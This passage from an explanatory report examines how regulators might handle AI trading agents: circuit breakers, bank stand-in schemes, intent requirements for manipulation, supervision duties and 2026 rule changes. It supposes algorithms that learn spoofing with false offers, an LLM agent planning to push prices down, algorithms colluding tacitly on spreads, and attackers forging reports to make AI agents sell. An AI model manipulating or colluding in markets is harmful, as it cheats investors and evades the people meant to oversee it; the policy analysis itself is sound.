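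Stopping an algorithm also hurts other traders, because the algorithms an authority might want to stop are often the ones offering to buy. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. While some shares were not trading, firms could not easily value the funds that held them, so they were less willing to trade those funds.

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended the circuit breaker. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first pause had a good reason to sell quickly.

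An attacker could deliberately trigger a trading pause to cause panic. For example, the attacker could bet against a company's shares, publish a forged report that makes AI agents sell, and wait for the pause to frighten other investors. Someone who only wanted to cause disruption wouldn't need the bet. A switch that halts the whole market would also attract hackers, since whoever controlled it could close the market without making any trades.

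A less drastic option is to let a suspect agent cancel orders and reduce its positions, but not open new ones. An exchange could also lower the agent's limits while a person investigates. Both would reduce the harm from a false alert. But a manipulator might still need to sell at the inflated price, which the first option would allow, so investigators would have to watch those sales too.

### Letting one bank stand in for another

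If an attack stops a bank from working, its customers need money before investigators identify the attacker. Breeden, discussing cyber disruption rather than manipulation, asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions. Her model was Ukraine's Power Banking programme, which began in 2022 as a shared network of branches that could stay open during blackouts. Customers of one bank could also withdraw cash from another's machines. As an alternative, she asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems of their own.

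A bank standing in for another would need to know who the other bank's customers are and how much they have. Banks in Sheltered Harbor, a programme the US financial industry started in 2015, save an encrypted copy of their account data every night, away from their normal networks. But the copy doesn't include payments made since it was saved, and if an intruder quietly changed balances a week earlier, it may contain the altered balances too.

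The substitute bank also needs money to pay the failed bank's customers. If it lets each of a million customers withdraw £200, it needs £200 million before anyone knows whether the failed bank can repay it. A central bank could guarantee that sum. The guarantee would not help if both banks used the same flawed software and failed together, so the substitute should run on different systems.

### Proving manipulation without a manipulator

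The US ban on spoofing in futures applies only when a trader places an order intending to cancel it. For shares, authorities rely heavily on anti-fraud rules such as Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires an intent to deceive or manipulate (scienter), though courts often accept extreme recklessness as well.

A trader who designs an algorithm to manipulate a market can be convicted for what it does. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the US criminal ban on spoofing. The jury heard that about 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the program to act "like a decoy".

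If a firm's algorithm learned by itself to push prices down with false offers, the trading records could look just like Coscia's, but no programmer could testify about a decoy, because nobody asked for one. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) identifies this as a challenge under both Section 10(b) and the wire-fraud law. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, who argues that manipulation doctrine has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market.

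The case is easier to prove if the firm knew about the manipulation. If its surveillance staff notice the pattern and managers leave the algorithm running, a prosecutor can argue that the managers wanted the manipulation to continue or were reckless. A firm that never looks for manipulation is harder to convict, which gives firms a bad incentive.

An LLM agent might leave better evidence of intent if it writes down a plan to lower the price with false offers. A court would still have to decide whether the agent's plan counts as the firm's intent.

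The EU's Market Abuse Regulation avoids much of this difficulty. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it specifically includes algorithms that create such signals by placing or cancelling orders. A European regulator could therefore penalise the firm for the false offers without finding anyone who had planned them. The firm could defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. The maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its yearly turnover.

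Intent still matters for criminal cases in the EU, which requires most member states to criminalize serious, intentional manipulation. Britain has kept a civil test similar to the EU's since Brexit. India's Supreme Court held in 2006 that SEBI can impose civil penalties without proving a guilty mind.

Tacit collusion is harder to punish, even under the European test. If two market makers' algorithms have learned to keep a wide gap between buying and selling prices, their offers are still genuine and anyone can accept them, so a regulator would have to show that the prices themselves were artificial. Competition law may not help either, because it normally requires agreement or contact between the firms.

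### Who should pay when nobody planned it?

The main argument for judging manipulation by its effects is that investors lose the same amount whether or not anyone intended it. Intent-based rules let a firm keep the profits of manipulation it never noticed. But making a firm return the profits isn't enough to deter it. If the false offers earn £600,000 a year and regulators catch one such scheme in four, the firm keeps £450,000 on average. The penalty would have to exceed four times the profit, or £2.4 million, to make the scheme unprofitable.

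Penalties that large are hard to justify if a firm can't tell in advance whether it is breaking the law. An algorithm's harmless orders can become misleading when other firms change theirs. Some firms might respond to this uncertainty by offering fewer prices, which would make trading more expensive for everyone.

A duty of supervision holds firms responsible for things they can control, such as testing, limits and monitoring. Regulators already enforce such duties. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it broke the SEC's market access rule, and the SEC didn't have to show that anyone intended the faulty trades. In 2024, British regulators fined Citigroup's London business £61.6 million for weak controls after a trader's mistake led it to sell $1.4 billion of shares. EU rules also require firms to ensure that their trading algorithms don't behave in unintended ways.

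But a firm may formally meet this duty while its algorithm still does harm. AFM warns that a model can behave harmfully despite built-in constraints, and that later training can weaken those constraints. It wants firms to show that the constraints still work after deployment and retraining. It can also be unclear who has the duty. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), it is unsettled whether a US company whose software lets retail customers' agents place orders counts as a broker.

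The case for requiring proof of intent is strongest when authorities want to imprison someone or call them a fraud. The requirement protects traders who honestly change their minds and engineers whose careful work goes wrong. But the more freedom a firm gives its agent, the harder it is to prove that any person intended the result. A rule meant to protect people who make honest mistakes could therefore reward firms for giving up control of their agents.

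Regulators could reasonably use these tests for different penalties, recovering gains on the basis of effects, fining firms for poor supervision and requiring intent for criminal punishment. European law is already fairly close to this. In the United States, the largest gap is in civil manipulation cases, where proof of poor supervision may lead to a fine but leave the manipulation unproved.

### New rules and proposals by late 2026

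India's securities regulator, SEBI, has made the most specific promises about AI in trading. In August, its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that planned rules would require kill switches and humans in the loop, according to Outlook Money's *Sebi to Issue AI/ML Guidelines for Capital Markets*. In mid-November, Mint's *Sebi to issue AI guidelines for capital markets soon* (2026) reported that the rules had not yet been issued. SEBI already holds firms fully responsible for the AI tools they use, including those they buy.

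India's central bank has moved in the other direction on kill switches. Its June draft on banks' models envisaged one, but the final guidance of 3 December doesn't set standards or a deadline for them, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. Instead, boards are accountable for the risks. Kumari (2026) reports in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* that the guidance does ask for extra safeguards, including human oversight, for AI that can act independently. The flexibility on kill switches may suit small lenders, but it gives customers less assurance that every bank can stop a faulty agent quickly.

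In Britain, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, and both authorities agreed in April to take steps, according to Computer Weekly. Breeden has since acknowledged that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents. The Treasury plans to consult on how to regulate payments that agents make. None of this has yet produced a market-wide kill switch or a new test for manipulation by AI.

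US regulators have not replaced the intent requirement either. Hall (2026) returned to the problem in September, writing that securities law often assumes an identifiable human made a decision and stayed in control. He wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving the SEC to settle the rules through trial-and-error enforcement, as it did with cryptocurrency, according to Davis Polk. New legislation could give firms clearer duties, but lawmakers would have to write it before many firms use autonomous trading agents, when there is little evidence of how those agents behave.

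EU rules on market abuse and algorithmic trading already cover self-learning algorithms, but the AFM wants regulators to set clear standards of accountability before firms deploy trading agents widely. It has also opened a debate about whether authorities need new powers to intervene when interactions between models disrupt a market. Under the current rules, a regulator may find that every firm tested its algorithm properly and that no single algorithm caused the damage.
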